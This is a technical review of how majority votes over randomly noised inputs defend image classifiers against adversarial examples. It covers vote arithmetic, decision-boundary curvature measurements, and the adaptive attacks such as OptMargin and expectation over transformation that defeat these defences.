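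### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose that only two labels compete, and that the base classifier gives the true one to a share p of all possible noisy copies. Among N copies, the number of correct votes K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(N−k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. The vote is right if K is more than N/2. Counting ties as failures, the probability of a correct result is:

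| True-label share p | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 54% | 73% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 13% | 0.07% |

With p = 0.6 and 100 copies, the expected number of correct votes is 60, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A result of 50 or fewer is about two standard deviations below the mean and happens 2.7% of the time. With 1,000 copies, the expected number is 600 and the standard deviation is 15.5. A failure is then more than six standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion.

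By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. At p = 0.45, a single noisy copy is classified correctly 45% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 copies is almost never correct. Adding copies makes the outcome of the vote more certain but doesn't change p, which depends only on the input, the base classifier and the noise distribution.

A reliable vote requires more copies when p is close to one half. The true label's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of copies, N, but the random variation grows only with √N. If the distance between p and one half is halved, about four times as many copies are therefore needed for the same reliability.

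Liu and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 network with random self-ensemble, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and prediction, and sums the label probabilities from several noisy runs. Under weaker attacks, 50 runs gave an accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than a single run. Most of the benefit came from the first ten runs or so. Once the average L2 distortion exceeded 0.93, 50 runs did worse than one. Liu and colleagues suggest that most individual runs were wrong by then, so combining them outweighed the occasional run that was correct by chance.

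### Why the votes are independent

The binomial formula requires independent votes, and the votes of noisy copies are exactly independent once the input and the base classifier are fixed. Each copy's label then depends only on its own noise, which is drawn independently of the noise in the other copies. The votes are also independent for an adversarial example, even if the attacker knows the network and the noise distribution, because the attacker has to choose the input before the defender draws the noise.

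A vote among separately trained networks has no such protection. The networks are fixed before the attack, so an attacker can design an input against all of them. The attacker may need access to only one, because Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an input made to fool one network often fools others. If all the networks make the same mistake on an image, voting doesn't correct it. Adding a network also takes training time and storage, while adding a noisy copy takes only another run of the same network.

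Although the noise in each copy is independent, every copy contains the same adversarial change, and the same network labels them all. The vote therefore removes only the effect of chance in any single draw of noise.

Because the votes are independent, a defender can also bound the risk that chance decided the result. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), which adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the input, follows a procedure from Cohen and colleagues. The procedure uses one set of copies to find the leading label and a second set to count the votes for it. It then calculates a lower limit for the label's true share of the vote at a chosen confidence level, and abstains unless that limit is above one half. At 99.9% confidence, 60 votes out of 100 give a limit of about 0.44, so the procedure abstains. With 600 out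 of 1,000, the limit is about 0.55, so it returns the label.

Cao and Gong's vote has no such check. It returns the leading label even if the margin is a single copy.

### One random draw or many

Other researchers were using randomness against adversarial examples at the same time, some with only one random copy per image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each ImageNet photograph from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 black frame. The network saw one of 12,528 possible versions of each image. Xie and colleagues used existing networks without retraining them, although Cao and Gong describe this type of defence as also requiring changes to training.

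Their results resemble those of the vote. They tested their method on 5,000 images that all their networks had labelled correctly, using attacks designed without taking the defence into account. On the Inception-v3 network, the random resizing and framing raised accuracy from 0% to 96.9% under the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack and from 0% to 98.3% under DeepFool. Under the fast gradient sign method with changes of 10 brightness levels, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 97.3%.

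The type of random change made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues varied only the brightness of the image, Inception-v3 correctly classified 79.4% of the DeepFool examples but just 34.5% of the Carlini and Wagner ones. In a test on 500 images, enlarging adversarial examples made for a 330 × 330 version by a single pixel, to 331 × 331, restored the correct label for 97.8% of the Carlini and Wagner examples.

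With one draw per image, the measured accuracy also estimates the average true-label share over randomly resized copies. The effect of a vote depends on how this share varies between images. If every image had a share of 0.6, a single draw would label 60% of them correctly and a vote over 100 copies about 97%. If 60% of the images had a share of 1 and the rest had a share of 0, the vote would add nothing. If every image had a share of 0.45, the vote would reduce the accuracy from 45% to 13%. A vote could therefore improve little on an average of 96.9%, but it could raise or lower an average of 52.4%.

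For a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, Xie and colleagues averaged an adversarially trained network's predictions over 30 random versions of each image, some of them mirrored. Their entry came second out of 107, with a score of 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the network alone. The gain comes from both the random resizing and the averaging.

Xie and colleagues thought it was computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 versions at once. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues bypassed the defence by optimising the adversarial change for its average effect over the random versions, so they did not have to attack each version separately.

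## 2018 to 2024: Which boundary shapes let noise restore the label

Even if an adversarial example lies just across the decision boundary, most of its noisy copies get the true label only if the boundary has a suitable shape. Several groups measured that shape between 2018 and 2024, and a short calculation helps interpret their results.

### A flat boundary

Suppose an adversarial example lies a distance t beyond a flat boundary, and each coordinate of the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the label. Movement straight towards or away from the boundary is a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. A copy gets the true label if this draw carries it back by more than t, so

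true-label share = Φ(−t/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. With σ = 0.1, the share is 0.31 at t = 0.05 and about 3 in 10 million at t = 0.5. Stronger noise brings the share closer to one half but never above it, so the vote fails at every noise level, however close the example is to the boundary.

### A slightly curved boundary

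Now let the wrong region be the inside of a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with its tip pointing at the clean input. A point at depth z beyond the tip and at a sideways distance s from the axis is in the wrong region if

z > κs²/2

Here κ is the curvature at the tip, which is 1 divided by the radius of the ball that fits there. This κ is not the confidence setting of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The adversarial example lies on the axis at depth t.

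Noise changes the depth of the example by a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, as before. It also moves the example sideways in the other d − 1 directions. The squares of these sideways movements average σ² each, so s² is close to σ²(d − 1). At that sideways distance the boundary has receded by κσ²(d − 1)/2, and the copy gets the true label if its new depth is smaller than this. Therefore

true-label share ≈ Φ( (κσ²(d − 1)/2 − t) / σ )

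For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072. With σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, the boundary recedes by 0.307, give or take 0.008 between draws.

| Depth t | Share, flat boundary | Share, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000003 | 0.03 |

The boundary in this example curves only slightly. The ball that fits the tip has a radius of 50, while the noise is about 5.5 long, and over that distance the boundary turns by about 6 degrees. Each of the 3,071 sideways directions contributes only 0.0001, but together they add up to the 0.307.

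The directions don't have to be equally curved, because the average recession depends only on their average curvature. If 100 directions had all the curvature and the rest were flat, the boundary would still recede by 0.307 on average. The amount would vary more between draws, by about 0.04, and the share at t = 0.05 would be about 0.99.

The vote succeeds if the overshoot t is less than κσ²(d − 1)/2, where κ is the boundary's average curvature. In Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 experiment, the squared length of the noise was about 0.41 and the targeted L2 attack had an average distortion of 0.19. If the attack overshot the boundary by 1% of that distortion, an average curvature of just over 0.009 would be enough. A ball with that curvature has a radius of about 108, more than 500 times the distortion.

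The same curvature protects clean inputs. A clean input 0.05 in front of the tip keeps its label in 99.98% of noisy copies, compared with 69% for a flat boundary. Both effects depend on the direction of the bend as well as its size. If the boundary bent the other way, with the true region inside the paraboloid, the same clean input would keep its label in only about 0.5% of copies, and the adversarial example would keep its wrong label in almost all of them.

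### A thin slab

Noise can also restore the label if the wrong region is a thin slab between two flat boundaries, with the true region on both sides. For a slab of width w, the share is

Φ(−t/σ) + Φ(−(w − t)/σ)

With σ = 0.1, about 62% of the noisy copies of an example in the middle of a slab 0.1 wide land outside the slab. That share falls below one half once the slab is wider than about 1.35σ. Only the noise across the slab counts, so extra dimensions don't help as they do with a curved boundary. If a third class lies on the far side, copies that land there lose the attacker's label without regaining the true one.

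### Boundary distances in random directions

He and colleagues examined the region around an adversarial example by following straight lines outwards from it and recording how far away the label first changed and what it changed to. On MNIST they used 784 random, mutually perpendicular directions and followed each one forwards and backwards, which gave 1,568 lines per image. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 of the 3,072 possible perpendicular directions.

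A short step in nearly every direction from minimum-distortion examples made by the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack led back into the region of the original class. A single flat boundary can't explain this, since it could be crossed in at most half of the 1,568 directions tested. The region of the wrong class must be thin or have a curved boundary.

He and colleagues also calculated purity, the largest share of directions that led to any one neighbouring class. It was especially high around the minimum-distortion examples. Directions from clean images led to a wider mix of classes, though the difference was smaller on CIFAR-10. High purity helps the vote only if the dominant neighbouring class is the true one, as it usually was for the minimum-distortion examples.

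The MNIST result has a weakness because He and colleagues limited pixel values to the range from black to white, which changed the directions of their lines. When *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* repeated this step for 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained perpendicular, and most were separated by much less than 90 degrees. Many of the lines may therefore have tested similar changes, such as a loss of contrast. This problem should be smaller for CIFAR-10, which has fewer fully black and white pixels.

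Larger changes, such as those made by the fast gradient sign method, left adversarial examples further from the boundaries in most directions, though not as far as clean images. He and colleagues trained a small network to tell clean from adversarial images by their boundary distances and purity. On ImageNet, it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images and missed none of the Carlini and Wagner examples. With the fast gradient sign method, it wrongly flagged 39% of the clean images and missed 41% of the adversarial ones, only slightly better than guessing.

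In a test on 450 ImageNet images, a majority vote over noisy copies raised accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack from 0% to 64%, close to the 66% it reached on clean images. Under the fast gradient sign method, the vote left accuracy at 22%. The noise was about 22 times as long as the changes made by the Carlini and Wagner attack, but shorter than those made by the fast gradient sign method.

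### Which way real boundaries bend

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured the boundary's curvature directly. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, on CIFAR-10 and found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 clean images. At each point they calculated the curvature along perpendicular directions within the boundary. It was close to zero in the large majority of directions, and in the rest it was positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values.

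The meaning of "negative" curvature depends on a sign convention. In their algorithm for detecting adversarial examples, Fawzi and colleagues subtract the score of the image's current label from the score of a neighbouring label. The difference is below zero at the image, zero on the boundary and above zero beyond it. If the curvature is negative, the difference falls with sideways movement from the nearest boundary point, so the boundary is reached again only further from the image. It therefore bends away from the clean image, and the wrong region bulges towards the image, as in the paraboloid example.

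For an adversarial example the current label is the wrong one, so the subtraction is reversed and the average curvature should be positive. An earlier version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), tested this. On LeNet the sign was as expected for 97% of clean images and 96% of adversarial ones, and on NiN for 94% and 93%. (The row labels in the paper's table give the signs the other way round, which contradicts its text and its algorithm.)

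Fawzi and colleagues used this asymmetry to recover labels without retraining. Their algorithm tries many random directions at the input, estimates the average curvature towards each of the other classes, and returns the class with the most positive value. On ImageNet adversarial examples made with DeepFool, a minimum-distortion attack, it recovered the correct label for 92% on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Detection became less accurate when they multiplied the adversarial changes by 2 or 5. The paraboloid formula gives the same trend, because the share falls as t grows.

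Different images share many of their curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions from 100 training images and kept the 200 that best represented them. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise within these 200 directions than outside them. Adversarial changes to its inputs had 64% of their length within these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. Random noise therefore puts only about 6% of its squared length there, so curvature in these directions contributes less to the vote than its size suggests.

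An adversarial example seems to lie in an outlying part of the large region that also contains real images of the wrong class, not in a small separate region. Fawzi and colleagues studied 1,000 pairs of images, each made up of a real image and an adversarial example that the network wrongly gave the same label. For each pair, they looked for a path between the two images that never left the region with that label. Their results suggest that such a path always exists, and the paths they found were almost straight. The region could still be thin or curved near the adversarial example.

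*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) disputes the mathematics of these measurements but reports the same direction of curvature. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature should be 1, the curvature formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli restated in 2019 was off by about 150 on average. The paper acknowledges that the earlier studies may still have calculated correct values for their own networks. A corrected formula, applied to smooth versions of ResNet-50 after ordinary training, still tended to give negative average curvature near clean CIFAR-10 images.

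Part of this bias may come from measuring curvature at the boundary point nearest the image. If the boundary curved around the image there with a radius smaller than its distance from the image, another boundary point would be nearer. This limits positive curvature at the nearest point, but not negative curvature. The tip of a bulge towards the image is also a likely place for the nearest point. The bias would then be less surprising, but it would still help the vote, because a minimum-distortion attack also searches for the nearest point.

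Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes the same effect and attributes networks' resistance to random noise to the boundaries being flat in most directions. This flatness explains why noise rarely harms a clean image, but not why it repairs an adversarial one. The repair also depends on the small curvatures, because thousands of them can add up even if each looks like zero on a graph.

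### How noise changes the class scores

Noise can also weaken the wrong label without changing the outcome of the vote. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues (2019) used noise as a probe rather than to restore the label directly. They added noise to the input many times and measured the average change in the difference between two classes' logits. They then compared this change with typical values from training data, separately for each pair of classes, because some classes are easier to confuse than others.

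Suppose the attacker's label leads the true one by 3 logits without noise and by an average of 1 logit with noise. A vote over the noisy copies would probably still return the attacker's label. But the same noise should barely change the lead of a clean image's label, so the drop suggests an attack. The class that gains most under noise is also a good guess at the true label. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes the idea behind this as noise partly undoing the adversarial change.

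This test is closely related to the curvature measurements. If F is the logit difference between the true label and the attacker's, its average change under weak Gaussian noise is approximately

(σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of F over all coordinates)

The first derivatives cancel out because the noise is equally likely to go either way. Fawzi and colleagues' algorithm averages over random directions to estimate nearly the same sum of second derivatives, omitting only the direction straight through the boundary. Both methods therefore detect a small change in the average, while the vote changes only if the change is large enough to reverse the order of the labels in most copies.

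Roth and colleagues doubted that plain noise could recover labels without losing too much accuracy. Cao and Gong's vote does so against minimum-distortion attacks, but the doubt is more justified for the fast gradient sign method. The probe assumes that all adversarial examples are as sensitive to noise as those from standard attacks, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls a common misconception.

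### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go on

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, compared nine attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The researchers then added random noise of up to 8 levels to the adversarial examples. They tested an ordinary network and several adversarially trained ones, including one trained with the TRADES method. The table gives the accuracy before and after the noise.

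| Attack | Ordinary network, before | After | TRADES network, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.78% | 91.32% | 84.92% | 84.69% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 53.56% | 69.33% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 59.69% | 71.29% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 58.15% | 65.48% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% | 59.45% | 67.79% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fixed limit | 0.00% | 15.97% | 54.47% | 58.65% |
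| Projected gradient descent | 0.00% | 0.00% | 55.83% | 56.03% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to where each attack stops. FAB and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works. Square and RayS use only the network's outputs and tend to stop at the first success to save queries. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the classifier's error until its steps run out, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The Carlini and Wagner attack in this test also used the whole limit to increase the wrong label's lead, unlike the minimum-distortion version that Cao and Gong used.

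On the ordinary network, recovery ranges from almost complete to none, depending on the attack. The network's boundary and the noise are the same in every row, so the difference must come from the depth and position of the adversarial examples.

On the ordinary network, noise restored about 89% of the accuracy that FAB had removed. On the TRADES network it restored about 50%, since FAB lowered the accuracy by 31.4 points and noise raised it by 15.8. The same calculation for six other adversarially trained networks gives between 45% and 53%. When an example has only just crossed a flat boundary, noise restores its label half the time, so these figures fit the finding that adversarial training flattens boundaries. The exception is an eighth network, trained with the basic form of adversarial training, on which noise restored almost none of the lost accuracy.

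These figures come from single noisy copies rather than majority votes. With true-label shares close to one half, voting would improve accuracy little or even reduce it.

Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the random noise with a calculated change of the same maximum size, in a method called Hedge Defense. It moves the input to raise the classifier's error summed over all possible labels. After adversarial training, the true class's score tends to vary less steeply than the wrong classes' scores, so the move usually weakens the wrong label most. On the TRADES network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy to 74.31% under FAB and 58.99% under projected gradient descent. On the ordinary network, it did no better than random noise.

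### How much noise a label survives

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how much noise an image can take before its label changes, whether that label is right or wrong. An image's 0.7-persistence is the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep the label. The researchers found it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

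At distance t from a flat boundary, at least 70% of the copies keep their label if σ is at most about 1.9t. This is true on both sides, so a clean image and an adversarial example at equal distances have the same persistence. If the boundary is curved, their persistence can differ. In the paraboloid example with κ = 0.02, an adversarial example at t = 0.05 has a persistence of 0.033, compared with 0.095 for a flat boundary. For a clean image at the same distance, at least 99% of the copies keep the label at every σ.

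Bell and colleagues found such an asymmetry on ImageNet. They attacked photographs of goldfinches, using 28 randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. The average persistence was 0.0146 for the clean images and 0.0011 for the adversarial ones on the network VGG16, and 0.0155 and 0.0049 on AlexNet. When they moved along a straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial example that VGG16 labelled an indigo bunting, the persistence dropped sharply at the boundary and stayed low beyond it. They took this as evidence that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

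Their MNIST results suggest that this depends on the type of network. The table gives the average 0.7-persistence for some of their networks, each tested on 300 clean and 300 adversarial images.

| Network | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, weakest regularisation | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 0.78 | 0.08 |
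| Convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |

In the one-layer networks, adversarial examples kept their labels under noise more reliably than clean images did. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the much larger changes needed to fool these networks. These networks are also nearly linear, so their boundaries should be almost flat, and noise near such boundaries can't favour the true class. Tabacof and Valle's linear classifier behaved similarly under strong noise.

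Low persistence means only that the wrong label is fragile. In the indigo bunting example, goldfinch became the most common label again for a short range of noise levels, and then other classes replaced it. For some other images, the original class never became the most common label again, so a vote would reject the attacker's label and still be wrong.

This also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting results. Bell and colleagues found that weak noise changed the labels produced by projected gradient descent, while Wu and colleagues found that noise restored none of the accuracy lost to the same attack. Noise can replace one wrong label with another, which lowers persistence but leaves accuracy at zero. The two studies also used different images and networks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

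### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a model that fits these measurements less well. Like Tanay and Griffin, they assume that real images lie on a thin sheet, or manifold. In their account, training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that the boundary passes below the images of one class and above those of the other. An attack needs only a tiny step off the sheet, through the bottom of a dimple, to reach a large region with the wrong label.

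Several of their experiments support the claims that the boundary lies close to the images and that attacks push images mainly perpendicular to the sheet. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then only fluctuated. They also approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and split adversarial changes into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the label, while the part along the sheet had hardly any effect.

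The shape of a dimple is a problem for the vote. The boundary is furthest from the sheet at the bottom of the dimple and rises again on all sides to make room for images of the other class. A sideways move along the sheet would therefore put an adversarial example just below the bottom even deeper in the wrong region, so noise would favour the attacker's label. This is positive curvature in the sign convention of Fawzi and colleagues, who measured negative curvature on average.

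The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Shamir and colleagues estimate that the sheet has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the space around it, so only about 1% to 10% of the squared length of random noise lies along the sheet, and the rest lies in directions that leave it. Their drawings can show only one of those directions, while a real image has thousands, so they don't show how the boundary bends in the others. The boundary could curve towards the image along the sheet and away from it in most other directions, making its average curvature negative. None of these studies measured curvature separately for the two sets of directions.

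### Conditions for a correct vote

The calculations and measurements point to three conditions for the vote to restore the true label by a majority:

- The wrong region fills less than half of the noise distribution around the adversarial example. This can happen if the example lies at a small depth and the boundary bends away from the clean image, or if the region is thin.
- The rest of the distribution belongs mainly to the true class. Otherwise the attacker's label can win with less than half of the votes.
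- The base classifier is accurate on images with that much noise.

The third condition limits how far stronger noise can help with the first. In the paraboloid example, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share at t = 0.5 from 0.03 to more than 0.999. That calculation assumes every point outside the wrong region gets the true label, but a real network often gives very noisy images some third label. For comparison, Cao and Gong's limit of r = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.012.

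## 2018 to 2022: Adversarial examples built to survive the noise

An attacker can choose how far past the decision boundary to push an adversarial example, even though the defender chooses the network and the noise. The attacks behind the 2017 result stop almost as soon as they cross the boundary. This makes sense against the base classifier, because going further only makes the change easier to notice. But stopping so early leaves the example vulnerable to a vote over noisy copies, and an attacker who knows about the vote can push the example further to counter it.

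### Larger changes in the same direction

Cao and Gong tested this themselves. They made adversarial examples against the base classifier, then multiplied each change δ to a clean input x by a constant, 1 + α. The new image is x + (1 + α)δ, with pixel values limited to the range from black to white.

On MNIST, this worked best with the L2 attack. The vote returned the attacker's label for half of the images at 1.25 times the original change, and for a maximum of 64% at twice the original. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack worked best, succeeding on half of the images at 1.75 times the original change and on a maximum of 85% at 2.8 times. Even larger changes succeeded less often because they carried the image through the target label's region and into another one. A targeted success rate counts such an image as a failed attack even if the vote's label is still wrong, so the vote may have been wrong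 more often than these figures suggest.

The 25% figure also gives a rough idea of the boundary's shape. Increasing the L2 attack's average distortion by a quarter moves a typical MNIST image up to about 0.5 past the boundary. About half the images resisted at this distance, which fits a boundary that curves away from the clean image rather than a flat one, although the lower contrast of noisy MNIST images may also have helped.

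The high-confidence version of the Carlini and Wagner attack is more efficient because it searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong label a set lead, κ, instead of enlarging an existing change. With κ at about 20, it fooled the vote on every MNIST image, with average distortion 70% higher than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, a 100% success rate required twice the distortion. Cao and Gong made these examples against the base classifier alone, using an attack older than their defence, so the attacker needed to know nothing about the noise except that a larger change would help.

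Using a single value of κ for all images distorts some of them more than necessary, because some images need a smaller lead than others. In another test, Cao and Gong tried values of κ up to 40 and kept the smallest successful change for each image and target. The attack still succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST (32%) and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 (44%).

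Cao and Gong object that people can no longer see the original digit in many of the high-confidence MNIST images. For example, a 2 that the attack turned into a 9 is hard to recognise as a 2. Such an image isn't an adversarial example, so the real success rates are lower than measured. The objection is fair for MNIST but hardly applies to CIFAR-10, where twice the usual L2 distortion is about 0.38. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than 2 of the 255 brightness levels per coordinate.

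### OptMargin

Cao and Gong suggested that future researchers might look for adversarial examples that are robust to random noise. In 2018, He and colleagues did so with an attack called OptMargin. It looks for the smallest change that fools the base classifier at 20 points at once: the altered image and 19 copies of it, each shifted by a fixed amount in a different random direction.

He and colleagues repeated their test of the vote with these examples. On MNIST, its accuracy fell to 1%, from 95% against minimum-distortion examples. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 71% to 5%. The mean distortion (root mean square per pixel value) rose from 0.073 to 0.158 on MNIST, where the scale runs from 0 to 1, and from 0.82 to 1.13 on CIFAR-10, where it runs from 0 to 255. The MNIST changes are visible, though He and colleagues say the original digit is still distinct. The CIFAR-10 changes average about one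 brightness level and are very hard to see.

Testing an adversarial image against 19 random shifts is enough for it to keep its wrong label under noise the attacker has never seen. When a boundary curves slightly in thousands of directions, almost every random shift of a given length has nearly the same effect, so an image that keeps its wrong label under 19 of them will keep it under most others. The shifts were also longer than the noise in the vote, by a factor of about 1.7 on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10, which left a margin of safety.

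The table compares these attacks. Distortion is relative to the minimum-distortion attack in the same experiment, and OptMargin's success rate is the share of images the vote mislabelled.

| Attack on the vote | MNIST, success | MNIST, distortion | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified, targeted | 64% | 2.0× | 85% | 2.8× |
| High-confidence, one κ, targeted | 100% | 1.7× | 100% | 2.0× |
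| High-confidence, best κ per image, targeted | 100% | 1.3× | 100% | 1.4× |
| OptMargin, untargeted | 99% | 2.2× | 95% | 1.4× |

The two groups used different networks, so small differences between their results mean little. But OptMargin doesn't seem to be the attack that distorts MNIST images least, probably because the shifts it was designed to withstand were longer than necessary. He and colleagues report that high-confidence attacks need far more distortion, but they set κ to 40, about twice what Cao and Gong needed on MNIST.

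OptMargin also takes little compute. Each step runs the network 20 times, while the defender runs it 100 times to classify a single image. In the slowest case, an attack took about eight minutes per image on one graphics card.

The vote therefore made attacks harder without ruling them out. Cao and Gong had aimed only to increase the distortion or lower the success rate without losing accuracy on clean images, and the vote achieved that. The extra distortion matters only if it makes the change noticeable. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 37% more distortion, but the change was still close to invisible. Adversarial training, by comparison, raised the distortion of the minimum-distortion attack from 0.82 to 3.83 brightness levels. On MNIST, the vote raised the distortion more than adversarial training did, which raised it only from 0.073 to 0.088.

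Combining the vote with adversarial training didn't stop OptMargin either. The combined defence correctly labelled 10% of the OptMargin examples on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues could still tell OptMargin examples from clean images with 90.4% accuracy by measuring each image's distances to the surrounding decision boundaries, but they warn that a more sophisticated attack might imitate those distances too.

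### Why secret random draws give little protection

A defender who uses random noise gains little from the fact that the attacker can't know the draws in advance. A vote over 1,000 copies is reliable because its result hardly depends on the particular draws, so an attacker who knows the network and the noise distribution can draw another 1,000 copies and get almost the same count. The more copies the defender uses, the more predictable the vote becomes for both sides.

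*Stochastic Security* (2020) expresses this formally. If T(x) is a random version of the input x and f gives the network's scores, then the average

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

is an ordinary fixed classifier, even though T(x) is random. (This version averages the scores, while a majority vote counts labels.) An attacker can look for adversarial examples of F just as for those of any other classifier.

The attacker has to estimate F. To use a gradient attack, they need to know which small changes to the input would raise the classifier's error, and a single random draw gives only a noisy estimate of this. Athalye and colleagues average the estimates from many draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With 30 draws, the random part of the estimate shrinks by a factor of √30, or about 5.5,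 while the part that all the draws share stays the same. Averaging the scores also avoids the jumps in a vote count.

Athalye and colleagues used this against the random resizing defence of Xie and colleagues. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack had reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 32.8%. Its changes were too specific to the small, fixed set of resized versions it used. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random versions instead and reduced the accuracy to 0%, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031. Their attack also made the network give the attacker's chosen label for every image, even though they counted it as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

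The result was similar for a defence that randomly switches off some units inside the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at the same limit. The defenders had tested it only with single-step attacks, which use one random draw.

In these cases the defence hid the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples, but did not remove the examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient, and they found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They also reject the argument that averaging is too slow to be a threat. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that can be attacked equally successfully in one second.

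Too few draws can also mislead people who evaluate attacks. *Stochastic Security* notes that many tests had judged a random classifier by a single draw, or by about 10 to 30. An altered image may fool the classifier on a few draws and still fail against the average. The paper therefore recommends using enough draws to approximate F closely before declaring an attack successful.

Using few draws per decision is a weakness for the defender as well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues, describes a random classifier that mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. More draws would fix this, but the classifier would take longer to run.

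### A detector based on noise

Roth and colleagues' detector, which flags an input if noise changes its class scores too much, failed for a slightly different reason. It was supposed to catch 71.4% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and Roth and colleagues had even tested it against an attack that averaged over the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's measurement into two parts. The first is large if noise often weakens the wrong label, and the second is large if the network is unusually confident in that label without noise. Minimum-distortion attacks produce a large first part, while projected gradient descent produces a large second part. An attack that averages over the noise reduces the first part but leaves the second unchanged, so the detector could still catch the attack that Roth and colleagues tried.

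To get past the detector, an adversarial example has to resemble a clean image in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image of another class and looked for a small change to the input that would make the network's scores match the scores for that image. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it flags some clean images by mistake. *Are Odds Really Odd?*, by Hosseini and colleagues, had independently presented a very similar attack in 2019.

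### The 2020 comparison

Researchers had tested most of these defences separately, with different networks and attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared many of them under the same conditions. The comparison covered random noise and fixed operations such as compressing the image or reducing its number of colours.

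All of these methods worked about equally well against attackers who were unaware of the defence. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0%, and a suitable amount of disturbance restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. Recovery depended on the size of the disturbance rather than its type. Fixed compression recovered as many labels as Gaussian noise did, so randomness isn't necessary. The labels can be recovered because the adversarial example lies where almost any moderate change will undo it.

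Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute this fragility to how attacks produce adversarial examples. They were more likely to find unusual gradients around examples with smaller distortions. The network's scores also curved much more sharply around adversarial examples than around clean images.

They explain that an attacker can escape by making a larger adversarial change. After a minimum-distortion attack, a wide range of noise levels will undo the change and still leave the image recognisable to the network. As the change grows, this range narrows and eventually disappears. The attacker doesn't need to know which kind of noise the defender uses.

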